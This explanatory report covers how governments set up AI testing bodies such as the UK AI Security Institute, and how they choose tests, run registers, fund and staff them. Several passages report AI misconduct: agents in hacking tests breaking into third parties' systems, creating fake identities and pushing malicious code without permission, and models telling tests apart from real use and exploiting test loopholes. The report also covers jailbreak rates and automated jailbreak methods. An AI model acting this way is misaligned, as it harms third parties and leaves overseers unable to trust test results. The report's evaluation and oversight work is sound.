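# How governments build the capacity to test and understand AI systems alongside industry

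## Why governments test AI systems themselves

Several governments now run public organisations that test artificial intelligence (AI) systems and report the results to ministers, and sometimes to the public. Governments set them up because officials would otherwise get most of their information about AI systems from the companies that build them, which have a financial interest in selling them. Britain created the first of these organisations in 2023, and the United States announced its own in autumn that year. The European Union, Japan, Canada and Singapore have bodies that do similar work. Most of these bodies cannot order a company to do anything.

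### The vocabulary of testing

Governments usually test a model, which is a program that a company has trained on large amounts of data to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Companies rarely sell a model on its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes models as the engine of AI systems, which add other parts such as a user interface or a content filter. For example, the ChatGPT website is a system, and the language model behind it writes the answers. The company that trains a model is its developer, and a bank that uses the model to answer customers is a deployer.

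An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent told to arrange a business trip searches for flights, compares prices, fills in the booking form and tries another airline if the payment fails.

An evaluation is any structured test of an AI system's abilities, tendencies or weaknesses. A tester might give a model a practice copy of a company's computer network and record how far it breaks in. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which makes systems comparable. If one model solves 400 of 500 programming exercises and another solves 310, the first is better at those exercises, though not necessarily at programming in general. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for ways to make a system fail or cause harm. For example, a chemist might spend a week rewording requests to see whether a model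 will explain how to make a nerve agent. Unlike a benchmark, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, that the results depend heavily on who is on the team and how much access they have, and that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low.

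Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI system than without it. If 20 of 100 beginners complete a laboratory procedure using a search engine, and 30 of another 100 complete it when they also have a model to ask, the uplift is ten percentage points. Safeguards are the training, filters and account checks that developers use to prevent harmful use, such as a filter that blocks instructions for growing a dangerous virus. A model can be capable of a task and still refuse it, so a test of the product as sold measures ability and safeguards together. To measure ability alone, testers need a version with the safeguards off.

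### The information gap

A developer's staff can run a model at every stage of training, switch off its safeguards, repeat a test a thousand times and study how customers use the product. An official outside the company sees only the finished product and whatever the company decides to publish. Bengio and colleagues add that when a developer decides a risk is acceptable, no established mechanism exists for checking that decision before release.

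Companies vary widely in how much they publish about their AI systems. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveys 30 agents on the market. For 25 of them, the companies disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 it found no information about outside testing. Nine had published capability scores, often without safety results. The largest developers disclosed the most. A company may have run tests without publishing them, but officials who rely on public documents cannot tell whether it did.

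The published material is also hard to compare. Reich (2025), looking back in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* on nine months at the American testing body, complained that every company makes up its own exercises and calls them red-teaming. These problems can arise even when companies act in good faith, because the people who choose which tests to run, how hard to try and which results to publish work for a company that wants to release the model.

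Governments could narrow the gap by requiring developers to disclose more, which costs less than hiring scientists. But a disclosure is only as useful as the reader's ability to spot weak tests in it, and people mostly learn to do that by running tests. Timing is also a problem. AI abilities improve quickly while evidence of harm arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in the wrong rules, and one that waits may leave people exposed to harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A government with its own testers still faces the dilemma, but it doesn't have to wait for a company to volunteer the evidence.

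Governments can respond to the gap by finding out for themselves how AI systems behave, before and while making rules for those systems. This practice can be called "regulatory curiosity."

### The 2021 proposal

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) was an early proposal for governments to build a permanent capacity to measure and monitor AI. Whittlestone was a researcher at Cambridge, and Clark worked at Anthropic, an AI developer. They pointed out that governments already used inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI relied on convening experts now and then, which was too slow.

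Whittlestone and Clark defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a question, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time so that officials notice change. Their leading example was image recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems from five companies and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM, one of the five, updated its product in response. The following year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, evaluated more than a hundred face-recognition systems and also found large demographic differences. Both were occasional audits, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results. They also wanted governments to track research progress, computing costs and the spread of AI through the economy in the same way.

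They also argued that governments should do the central part of this work in-house. Civil servants would then set the questions, policymakers would get the results directly, and the state would gain staff who understood the technology and could advise other departments. Outside researchers could do parts of the work if the government set the objectives and kept the core data and tools.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, the gap between them and industry would widen, some product would take policymakers by surprise, and hurried lawmaking would follow. Meanwhile, companies would fund measurement schemes that suited themselves. The surprise came in late 2022 with ChatGPT, which increased fears that Britain's light-touch approach was not enough, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI policy. The British government did not rush to legislate.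 It set up a testing body and left the development of the most advanced models unregulated.

The testing bodies that governments later built differ from Whittlestone and Clark's proposal in two ways. The proposal had testers examine products any customer could buy, and it expressly ruled out privileged access to company information, but the new bodies asked to see models before release. They also asked a narrower set of questions than the proposal did, with much less attention to research trends or the spread of AI and much more to weapons and cyberattacks.

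### How the testing bodies arose

In April 2023 the British government formed a taskforce on the large, general models behind products such as ChatGPT, patterned on its COVID-19 vaccine unit. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that in May Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and persuaded each to let the taskforce test new models before release, an agreement no other country had. In November, the month of the first international AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute hired researchers from the companies to work alongside national-security officials, and by January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch.

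In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Reich, speaking a few weeks later, considered this a matter of branding. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, see a fundamental shift, because the new remit explicitly excludes bias and freedom of speech. That exclusion does seem to be a real change, since the institute might otherwise have studied those subjects. But it continued the tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks that it had run from the beginning.

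The American counterpart has had three names in three years. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the government housed it in NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Reich recalls that its first job was to design and run the tests that leading developers had already accepted in voluntary commitments to the White House. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies had adopted the change unevenly. The centre adopted it and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence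 (CAISSI).

NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the centre's current remit. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. It also examines systems from rival countries for hidden weaknesses and represents American interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. This last task is in slight tension with testing, since the centre evaluates the products of an industry whose interests it also defends abroad.

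The European Union came to testing through legislation. The European Commission's AI Office implements the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, and has a unit for AI safety.

Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to link these bodies in an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met that November in San Francisco. It began with ten members, including Singapore, Japan, Canada, France, Kenya and the EU, which belongs as a bloc. Some members joined before they had an institute, and Singapore's work began in an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre. The network runs joint exercises. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, having dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes also have.

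### Advising and enforcing

The UK institute and the US centre are advisory. They can test a model, tell the developer what is wrong with it and warn ministers, but the company decides whether to release it. Reich describes the US centre's purpose as informing the policymakers who might write rules. The EU AI Office can both examine a model and act against its developer. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* dates the Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act from 2 August 2026.

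There is a case for keeping testing separate from enforcement. Engineers will probably talk more freely to a visiting scientist than to someone who may later fine their employer, and an advisory body can change its methods without waiting for a legislature. Developers also benefit from the arrangement. Reich thinks the American commitments were easy to negotiate because companies could afterwards say that they had not relied only on their own tests, which might help them if someone sued after a disaster.

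Nobody has to follow an institute's advice. TIME pointed out in January 2025 that the British institute often did not disclose its results, or whether companies had acted on them, and that it had yet to prove that its testing made systems safer. Kore and Dhawan report a harsher criticism, that governments may use such institutes to delay or replace stricter regulation. Supporters answer that the institutes supply the technical knowledge that good rules need. Both can be true of the same institute, which is best judged by whether its findings ever lead to a rule or a changed product. Combining testing with regulation, as the EU has done, makes it quicker to act on findings but doesn't supply the scientists to produce them. These bodies also differ as much in their budgets and political control as in their legal powers.

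### The crash-test comparison

The nearest familiar equivalent is the car crash test, which illustrates well why the tester should not work for the manufacturer. A testing organisation obtains a new car, drives it into a barrier at a set speed, measures the forces on the dummies inside and publishes a rating. Buyers learn things the manufacturer might not have told them, and manufacturers start to design for the rating. Whittlestone and Clark hoped for a similar effect when they suggested public rankings of AI systems, similar to Energy Star, the American efficiency label for appliances.

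Reich's colleagues worried, though, that people would take an official test to mean that a system was safe. They kept repeating that they were "not a safety certification agency", and they had tested for only a few specific dangers.

Test results for AI systems can also go out of date quickly, whereas a crash rating stays valid for as long as the factory builds the same car. The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the US centre assessed it. Z.ai released the next version, GLM-5.3, 59 days after GLM-5.2. Developers also alter products without changing their names. Kore and Dhawan cite researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, who warn that small changes to a product can shift its behaviour unpredictably, so officials may learn little about one version from testing the previous one. This is a reason for monitoring in Whittlestone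 and Clark's sense, in which a government repeats its tests for as long as the product is in use.

AI systems are also harder to test than cars because their uses vary more. Cars carry people along roads, and engineers know from decades of accidents which collisions to simulate. The same AI model may help one person draft a contract and another attack a hospital's computers. No single test can represent all of these uses, and Bengio and colleagues warn that existing tests miss risks from new ones.

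Finally, an AI model may behave differently in tests than in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish between the two, and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A car behaves differently under test only if its maker has rigged it, but a model may do so without anyone at the company having intended it. Officials learn something about a model when it misbehaves in a test, but when it behaves well they still have to consider whether it recognised the test.

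## Deciding what the government needs to find out

A testing body can run only a fraction of the tests its staff can think of. The most reliable way to choose among them is to start from a decision an official has to make, ask what result would change it, and design a test that could produce that result.

In the usual process, described in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), officials ask what could go wrong and how bad it would be, turn the answers into requirements with thresholds, run the tests, and use the failure rates to decide whether to release, restrict or withdraw a system. Working backward from the decision helps identify tests that wouldn't affect it. For example, if ministers would do the same thing whether a model scored 40% or 90% on university physics questions, the test may still be good science, but it won't help them govern. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template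 for reporting tests, asks testers to state which decisions their results inform and which outcomes would trigger which actions. They should do this before the test, because people with a stake in the result can otherwise argue for a threshold that suits them once they know the score.

The decision also determines what to compare the system with. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) recommends that testers working for diplomats start with the task and the official responsible for it, then compare how staff do the task with AI to how the ministry already does it. If a system misreads one cable in fifty, testers need to know how often existing staff misread cables to judge whether that error rate is a problem.

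### Five kinds of question

Most government questions about AI systems concern their abilities, tendencies, safeguards, use or effects. Each topic needs its own evidence, and officials make mistakes when they treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

To find out what a model can do, testers switch off its safeguards and give it a hard task, good tools and enough computing power to finish. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the usual limits on computing power changes how capable an agent appears and how fast the field seems to be advancing. So a failure under a tight computing limit is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

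A model's tendencies are what it does when nobody has asked it to do harm. Testers put the model in a situation where misbehaving would help it finish its task, and count how often it misbehaves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one such test, which the company designed after agents in a hacking evaluation broke into a third party's systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs, while the new GPT-6 Astra never did. Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the same model had created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated software projects without permission. AISI, a government body, found this behaviour more often in GPT-6 Astra than in previous OpenAI models, the opposite of the trend in OpenAI's test. Both results can be right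 because a tendency depends heavily on the situation, so good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a real improvement, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the company may close a persistent attacker's account, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Officials need to know how much skill and time it takes to break the safeguards, which they can learn only by having capable people try. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method that produces jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

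Governments can learn how people use AI from company logs, surveys and the traces that agents leave in public. AISI analysed 177,000 tools built for AI agents to learn what tasks agents were performing, which no laboratory test could have shown. People may use a model almost entirely for spreadsheets even though it can write malware, and a mediocre model may do a great deal of damage because millions of people trust it with medical questions.

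Effects are the hardest to establish, because doing so means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. AISI and the British government's Future of Work Unit ran a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity on common workplace tasks. Such a study can show that an employee writes a report faster, but finding out whether the employer will hire fewer people next year takes labour-market data collected over a long period. A testing body that picks the questions that are easiest to answer will learn a lot about abilities but very little about effects. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that researchers neglect some problems simply because they are hard to measure. For example, openly hostile statements about a social group are easy to spot in a model's answers, but subtler prejudices remain after the training that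 removes such statements.

### From a decision to a test

A government may have to decide whether a model with strong hacking skills should go first to vetted users only. OpenAI faced this choice with GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 it announced that a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and that access for defenders would widen later. A head start lets defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool, but it leaves out honest security workers who aren't on the list.

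The restriction makes sense if the model can break into well-defended networks without expert help, and if attackers could get the public version to help them do so despite its safeguards. The model's ability and its safeguards need separate tests.

To test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, testers can use a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practice attacks. AISI's earlier range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. But the network is weakly defended, so a model that solves it may threaten only poorly defended organisations. AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. To test the safeguards, a red team can spend a fixed time trying to get the public version of the model to carry out a similar attack.

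Officials could then agree on a rule like the one below before anyone runs a test. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Hardened range, safeguards off | Red team against the public version | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in fewer than 1 run in 10 | Not needed | General release |
| Solved more often | No working attack within two weeks | General release with safeguards; unrestricted version for vetted users |
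| Solved more often | Working attack within two weeks | Vetted users only, until the developer fixes the weakness |

The first half of the evidence is now available. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved the range in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. This rules out the top row but doesn't show which of the other two applies, because AISI ran the test with the safeguards off. An official who read only the headline might restrict the model to vetted users without asking whether the public version could do any of this.

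A government also needs to define "hardened" before testing a model. OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical", its highest level, if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without a person guiding it. The company concluded that GPT-6 Astra qualified, partly because the model had broken out of a hardened browser. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by the word. A government that writes "hardened" into a rule without specifying which defences it means risks a legal dispute over the same question.

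Several things remain unknown even after both tests. Zero Energy had no security team watching it, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real security team might do better against the model than the result suggests, since Irregular found GPT-6 Astra hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion (52% against 51%). A test also cannot show whether hospitals and water companies would use the time that a restriction gave them. That time may be short, because AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Vetting users gives no protection against a model that attacks without being asked, as GPT-6 Astra did in the supply-chain simulations.

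The same result can be enough for a different decision. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. That advice doesn't depend on how well OpenAI's safeguards hold, because attackers will probably get comparable models sooner or later. Officials can reasonably act on less evidence when a mistake would do little harm, and if this advice turns out to be premature, organisations will have done some security work earlier than they needed to.

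### What registers and reports add

Officials need to know which models exist, who is responsible for them and which ones nobody has tested. They can't learn this from test results, which only show how a particular model behaved on a particular task. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes collecting this information in a national database of the most advanced models. Developers would register a model before releasing it and check the entry twice a year. The entry would cover the model's size, the data and computing used to train it, its security protections, the developer's own test results and the monitoring that follows release. Developers could also group related models into families, so testers who found a weakness in one model would know which others to check.

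Other industries have long had such registers. Chemical suppliers in the European Union must register, with safety data, every substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. The AI registers that existed in 2024 collected much less. New York City listed the algorithmic tools its agencies used. China required basic details and a self-assessment for certain algorithms, and the EU's planned register of high-risk systems was mainly a contact directory. None of them gave officials much insight into the most capable models. Agents would also need their own entries, because deployers can assemble them from models that someone else has registered.

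Deciding who must register is difficult. Lawmakers have mostly relied on the amount of computing used in training. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that developers increasingly improve models in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer before they answer, so a model below the threshold may be as capable as one above it. Thresholds based on cost also go out of date. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, cite a 2024 Californian bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

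*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the same governor commissioned, recommends deriving thresholds from the policy goal and staying free to replace the metric as well as the number. If the goal is to find every model that can attack a network, a test score is a better criterion than a count of operations, but officials can't test a model they don't know exists. It therefore seems sensible to use a crude threshold for registration and then properly test the models it turns up. Casper and colleagues add that an error at the registration stage does little harm, since a company that registers unnecessarily has only filled in some extra forms.

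Reporting duties cover events that testers didn't foresee. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers and officials couldn't learn from it. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency duties, which require companies to publish information, from reporting duties, which require them to give it to an agency in confidence. Publication lets outside researchers help with the analysis, while confidential reports can contain trade secrets and security details. The burden can be very small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months. Some governments have since passed reporting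 laws.

The obvious weakness of registers and reports is that companies write them. McKernon and colleagues propose fining companies that fail to comply and requiring business customers to check that a model is on the register. Those measures would get more models registered, but only testing can show whether an entry is true. The database would also need good protection because thieves and rival companies would want the information in it.

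### Learning before making rules

A government has to decide whether to hold back its rules on AI while it is still finding things out. Winter and Bullock, two legal scholars, think that it mostly should. Under their strategy, which they call "radical optionality," a government avoids heavy regulation for now and builds the capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They start from four assumptions. AI may bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

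If all this is true, governments should already be hiring specialists, testing models, protecting whistleblowers and collecting reports. Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" in how much money it would risk. Given the stakes, they would fund a measure that had a 95% chance of wasting the money and a 5% chance of helping. They would be much more reluctant to impose restrictions, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. In 1992, for example, the US Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers made largely obsolete almost at once.

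Their strongest argument is about lead times. It holds even for people who doubt that AI will transform the economy, though for them it justifies a smaller budget. The plan is weaker on when to stop preparing and act. When Bullock (2026) published a short version, one reader commented that deciding when to exercise the option was the harder problem. That problem has become more urgent since. In April 2026, AISI reported that a model had for the first time completed AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended network, and by December two models had completed the one on a hardened network. An institution that takes years to build will miss decisions that come up within months. The best response is to settle some of those decisions in advance. Winter and Bullock favour "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs, and a test result could be that condition.

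The opposite worry is that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock concede the risk and rely on elected politicians to control it. They also point out that most of their measures gather information without restricting anyone.

prof serious (2026), in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, is more hostile to early rules. The essay, by a British chartered engineer, objects to regulating for "speculative harms", which depend on guesses about abilities and uses that nobody can yet assess. Such rules can restrict the very experiments that would show whether the danger is real, so that uncertainty justifies the restriction and the restriction preserves the uncertainty. They may also protect established companies from new competitors, and they can shape technical designs that outlast the rules themselves. As an alternative, prof serious proposes an observatory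 with access to data and reports of incidents and near misses, and a direct line to bodies that can quickly change a system or restrict its use.

The proposal is serious, and it doesn't require waiting for victims, because it accepts tests and near misses as grounds for action. But the observatory would need legal rights to data and reports, which a legislature would have to grant before the harms were clear. Harm can also arrive too suddenly for a quick response. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful flights had led engineers to neglect safety warnings. A defender of the observatory could fairly answer that the warnings existed but didn't lead to the necessary action. The proposal therefore depends on giving the observatory a way to turn warnings into action, because publishing them would not have been enough to help the *Challenger*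 crew.

Casper and colleagues also make the most forceful objection to learning first, that it becomes an excuse for delay. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, and the fossil-fuel industry later made similar appeals. A company facing regulation can always ask for one more study, and it may control the data the study needs. Casper and colleagues therefore separate rules about what developers may do, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from rules about how they go about it, such as a required nutrition label. They argue that ignorance can be a reason to postpone the first kind of rule but is a reason to introduce the second kind sooner. They list fifteen measures that produce evidence, including registration, outside risk assessment and incident reports. By their count, Britain had adopted one of these as of February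 2025, by setting up its institute.

People who want to learn first can accept most of this list. Winter and Bullock ask for many of the same measures, and prof serious's observatory couldn't work without incident reports. The remaining dispute is about rules that limit what developers may build or sell. It seems reasonable to ask for better evidence for those rules, provided that someone has said what evidence would be enough. Someone who demands more evidence while opposing the duties that would produce it is probably trying to delay the rules.

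Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, challenge all these positions by doubting that government can do the technical work well, although Clark urged governments in 2021 to measure AI in-house. Hadfield and Clark point to the gap between legal language and anything an engineer could check. Canada's toy rules state how fast a flame may travel along a doll's fabric, but no equivalent exists for an AI system that is supposed to be "fair" or "robust". Industry bodies could write the details, but they would be making political choices that voters can't control. Hadfield and Clark also think that even if governments hired top engineers, public employment lacks the incentives and tolerance for risk that invention needs.

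Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Competition would push the regulators to invent cheaper and better methods, and the government would audit their results and could withdraw their licences. Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government would set a date by which every developer of the most advanced models must hire a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would license companies whose work gave high confidence that attackers couldn't use a model to help make certain toxins, and would make this standard more precise as it gained experience.

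AISI partly contradicts the claim that governments can't invent. It built a series of harder cyber ranges within months in 2026, and it has given away its testing software since 2024. But it is unusually well funded, with about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, according to Winter and Bullock. Testing a few leading models is also a much smaller job than supervising AI in every bank and car. Private regulators look more promising for those wider markets than for the most advanced models. Hadfield and Clark admit that competition between regulators would fail if only two or three companies built a type of AI, because the regulators would have too few customers. A regulator with so few customers also couldn't risk offending any of them.

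They also acknowledge the danger of weak oversight. Credit-rating agencies, which no government formally supervised, failed in the 2008 financial crisis, and the US aviation regulator's underfunded supervision of Boeing preceded the crashes of the 737 MAX. Under their scheme, officials would watch five or ten regulators instead of perhaps a thousand companies, and the regulators would have a motive to expose rivals who cheated. Winter and Bullock reply that someone in government must still be competent enough to grant and revoke the licences. In the biological example, the expert group would have to judge whether a red team's methods were up to date and whether its failure to break a model meant anything. That would be very hard for people who had never tried to break a model themselves.

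## Staffing, funding and placing a testing body

Few people know how to break an AI model, and the companies that build models want to hire them. A government that sets up a testing body has to compete for these people, equip them and decide which minister or office they answer to.

Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), drew a comparison with the Industrial Revolution in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Early laws to protect children in British mills achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them, so in 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. A testing body's job is easier in one respect, because only a handful of developers build the most capable models, but testing those models takes a wider range of skills than one kind of inspector could have.

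### The people and equipment

Machine-learning engineers connect a model to its tools, write the instructions it works under and keep long tests running. If they do this badly, the model fails for reasons that have little to do with its ability, and officials may conclude that it is harmless. Cybersecurity specialists build practice networks for the model to attack and read the records of each attack, partly to see whether the model broke in by its own ability or only benefited from a mistake in the set-up. Biologists and chemists judge answers that an engineer can't, since laboratory instructions can look convincing and still fail when someone tries them. Statisticians work out how often to repeat a test and whether the difference between two models could be due to chance.

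A testing body also needs its own security engineers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reported incidents in which AI agents under test or in development did things their operators hadn't intended. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that AISI had deliberately given its agent internet access. AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It is now restricting internet access, monitoring tests as they run and strengthening the sandboxes, the sealed environments in which agents work. This work takes staff time that a small body might prefer to spend on testing.

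Testers need computing power to run tests and open-weight models, which they have to host themselves. AISI has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Secure rooms and security clearances matter most for weapons tests, because testers can't judge a model's answer without knowing the right one, which may be a state secret. Clearance can take months, so a body that applies only when a developer offers it a model will probably be too late to test it.

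### What the money buys

The US centre gets $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts that at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, while Bullock says the British body gets ten times as much. The British body, AISI, reports a budget of £66 million per financial year. That is about $80 million at $1.21 to the pound and $100 million at $1.52, so exchange rates and rounding could explain the disagreement.

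The EU AI Office is hard to include in this comparison because its safety unit belongs to an organisation that also implements a law. The staff and budget of the whole office would therefore be a poor measure of how much testing it can do.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Dividing £66 million by 100 gives £660,000 for each, though the money also has to cover managers, policy staff, equipment and contracts. At that rate, and with the pound at $1.30, $10 million would support about twelve technical staff.

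The budget below is invented for illustration and assumes that a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including pension, insurance and payroll taxes. A more frugal body could employ a few more specialists.

| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| 16 technical specialists at $300,000 | $4.8 million |
| 6 managers, policy staff and administrators at $200,000 | $1.2 million |
| Computing and paid use of models | $1.5 million |
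| Outside red teams and laboratory studies | $1.5 million |
| Secure rooms, clearances and travel | $0.6 million |
| Reserve | $0.4 million |
| Total | $10 million |

The 16 specialists might be six machine-learning engineers, four cybersecurity experts, three biologists, a chemist and two statisticians. If the chemist resigns, the chemistry work stops until the body hires another. If each specialist works 44 weeks a year, the team has 704 working weeks. Suppose half of that time goes into building new tests and improving old ones, and a thorough test of one model takes eight people six weeks, or 48 working weeks. The team can then test about seven models a year. AISI, with its much larger staff, had tested more than 30 models by July 2026, according to the annual report of DSIT (2026), the science ministry that then housed it.

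Pay affects these numbers more than anything else in the table. If the body had to spend $1 million on each specialist to compete with developers, the same $4.8 million would hire four. Some tests need little computing. Thesis9 reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful attack on the Zero Energy range used about $50 of computing, and at that price $1.5 million would pay for 30,000 runs. Other tests cost far more, especially those that let a model work for days. However much computing the body has, it can't run useful tests without someone who can build a realistic network.

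A testing body also needs funding that lasts, because specialists are unlikely to leave secure jobs for an organisation that might lose its money next year. AISI advertises "long-term resourcing commitments" alongside its annual budget. The Tony Blair Institute's joint position paper *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) put the government's allocation to AISI at £400 million until the end of the decade. The government had given existing regulators £10 million to start building their own AI skills. The paper called for AISI to be more open about its spending so that people could judge whether the split was right. It also suggested that industry help pay for testing, as companies do in many regulated sectors. A compulsory levy would protect the testers' independence better than voluntary payments, which developers could threaten to withdraw after a bad result.

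### Hiring from the developers

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical people into government, while acknowledging that it pays less than the private sector. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

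Bullock doubts that governments can match industry pay, citing a hiring campaign in which Meta offered some researchers ten-figure pay packages. Bullock instead proposes reforming how governments hire and contract. Faster decisions and more flexible jobs would help recruit people who would accept lower pay but won't wait six months for an answer.

AISI's other attractions are mostly things a university can't provide. Its staff work with unreleased models, learn something about how developers build them and can use national supercomputers. The prime minister's office also backs them, so their results may affect what the government does. AISI says it set itself up "like a startup in the government". In 2024 AISI's *Our fourth progress report* announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit people who live there. More recently DSIT created a unit to find AI specialists for government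 and ran an exchange programme for outside experts.

Flexible terms can also keep some of a person's knowledge available after they leave a full-time job. When Leung stepped back for personal reasons in September 2026, the institute might have lost her entirely under a rigid civil service contract. Instead, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would stay on as vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

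People hired from developers may still own shares in their old employer, have friends there or hope to work there again. A testing body can require them to sell the shares and bar them from testing a recent employer's models. Refusing to hire them would remove the conflict but exclude many of the people who know best how developers train and test their systems. The British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, who examined AI safety, evidently thought the expertise worth the risk. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), attributes AISI's work so far to voluntary cooperation by companies and access to talent, and asks the government to protect and strengthen both.

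### What to do in house

Even AISI can't test everything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They advise against AISI funding research or leading the public sector's adoption of AI, though it already has more than £15 million in grants to give out. A reasonable division of work between AISI and outside testers depends on how secret the work is, how quickly the government needs the answer and what else the outside tester sells.

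A testing body should do most pre-release testing in house, because a developer may make a model available for only a short time before launch, and negotiating a new contract could take longer than the test. It can avoid this delay by signing standing agreements with outside red teams, but its own staff still have to decide what those teams should attempt.

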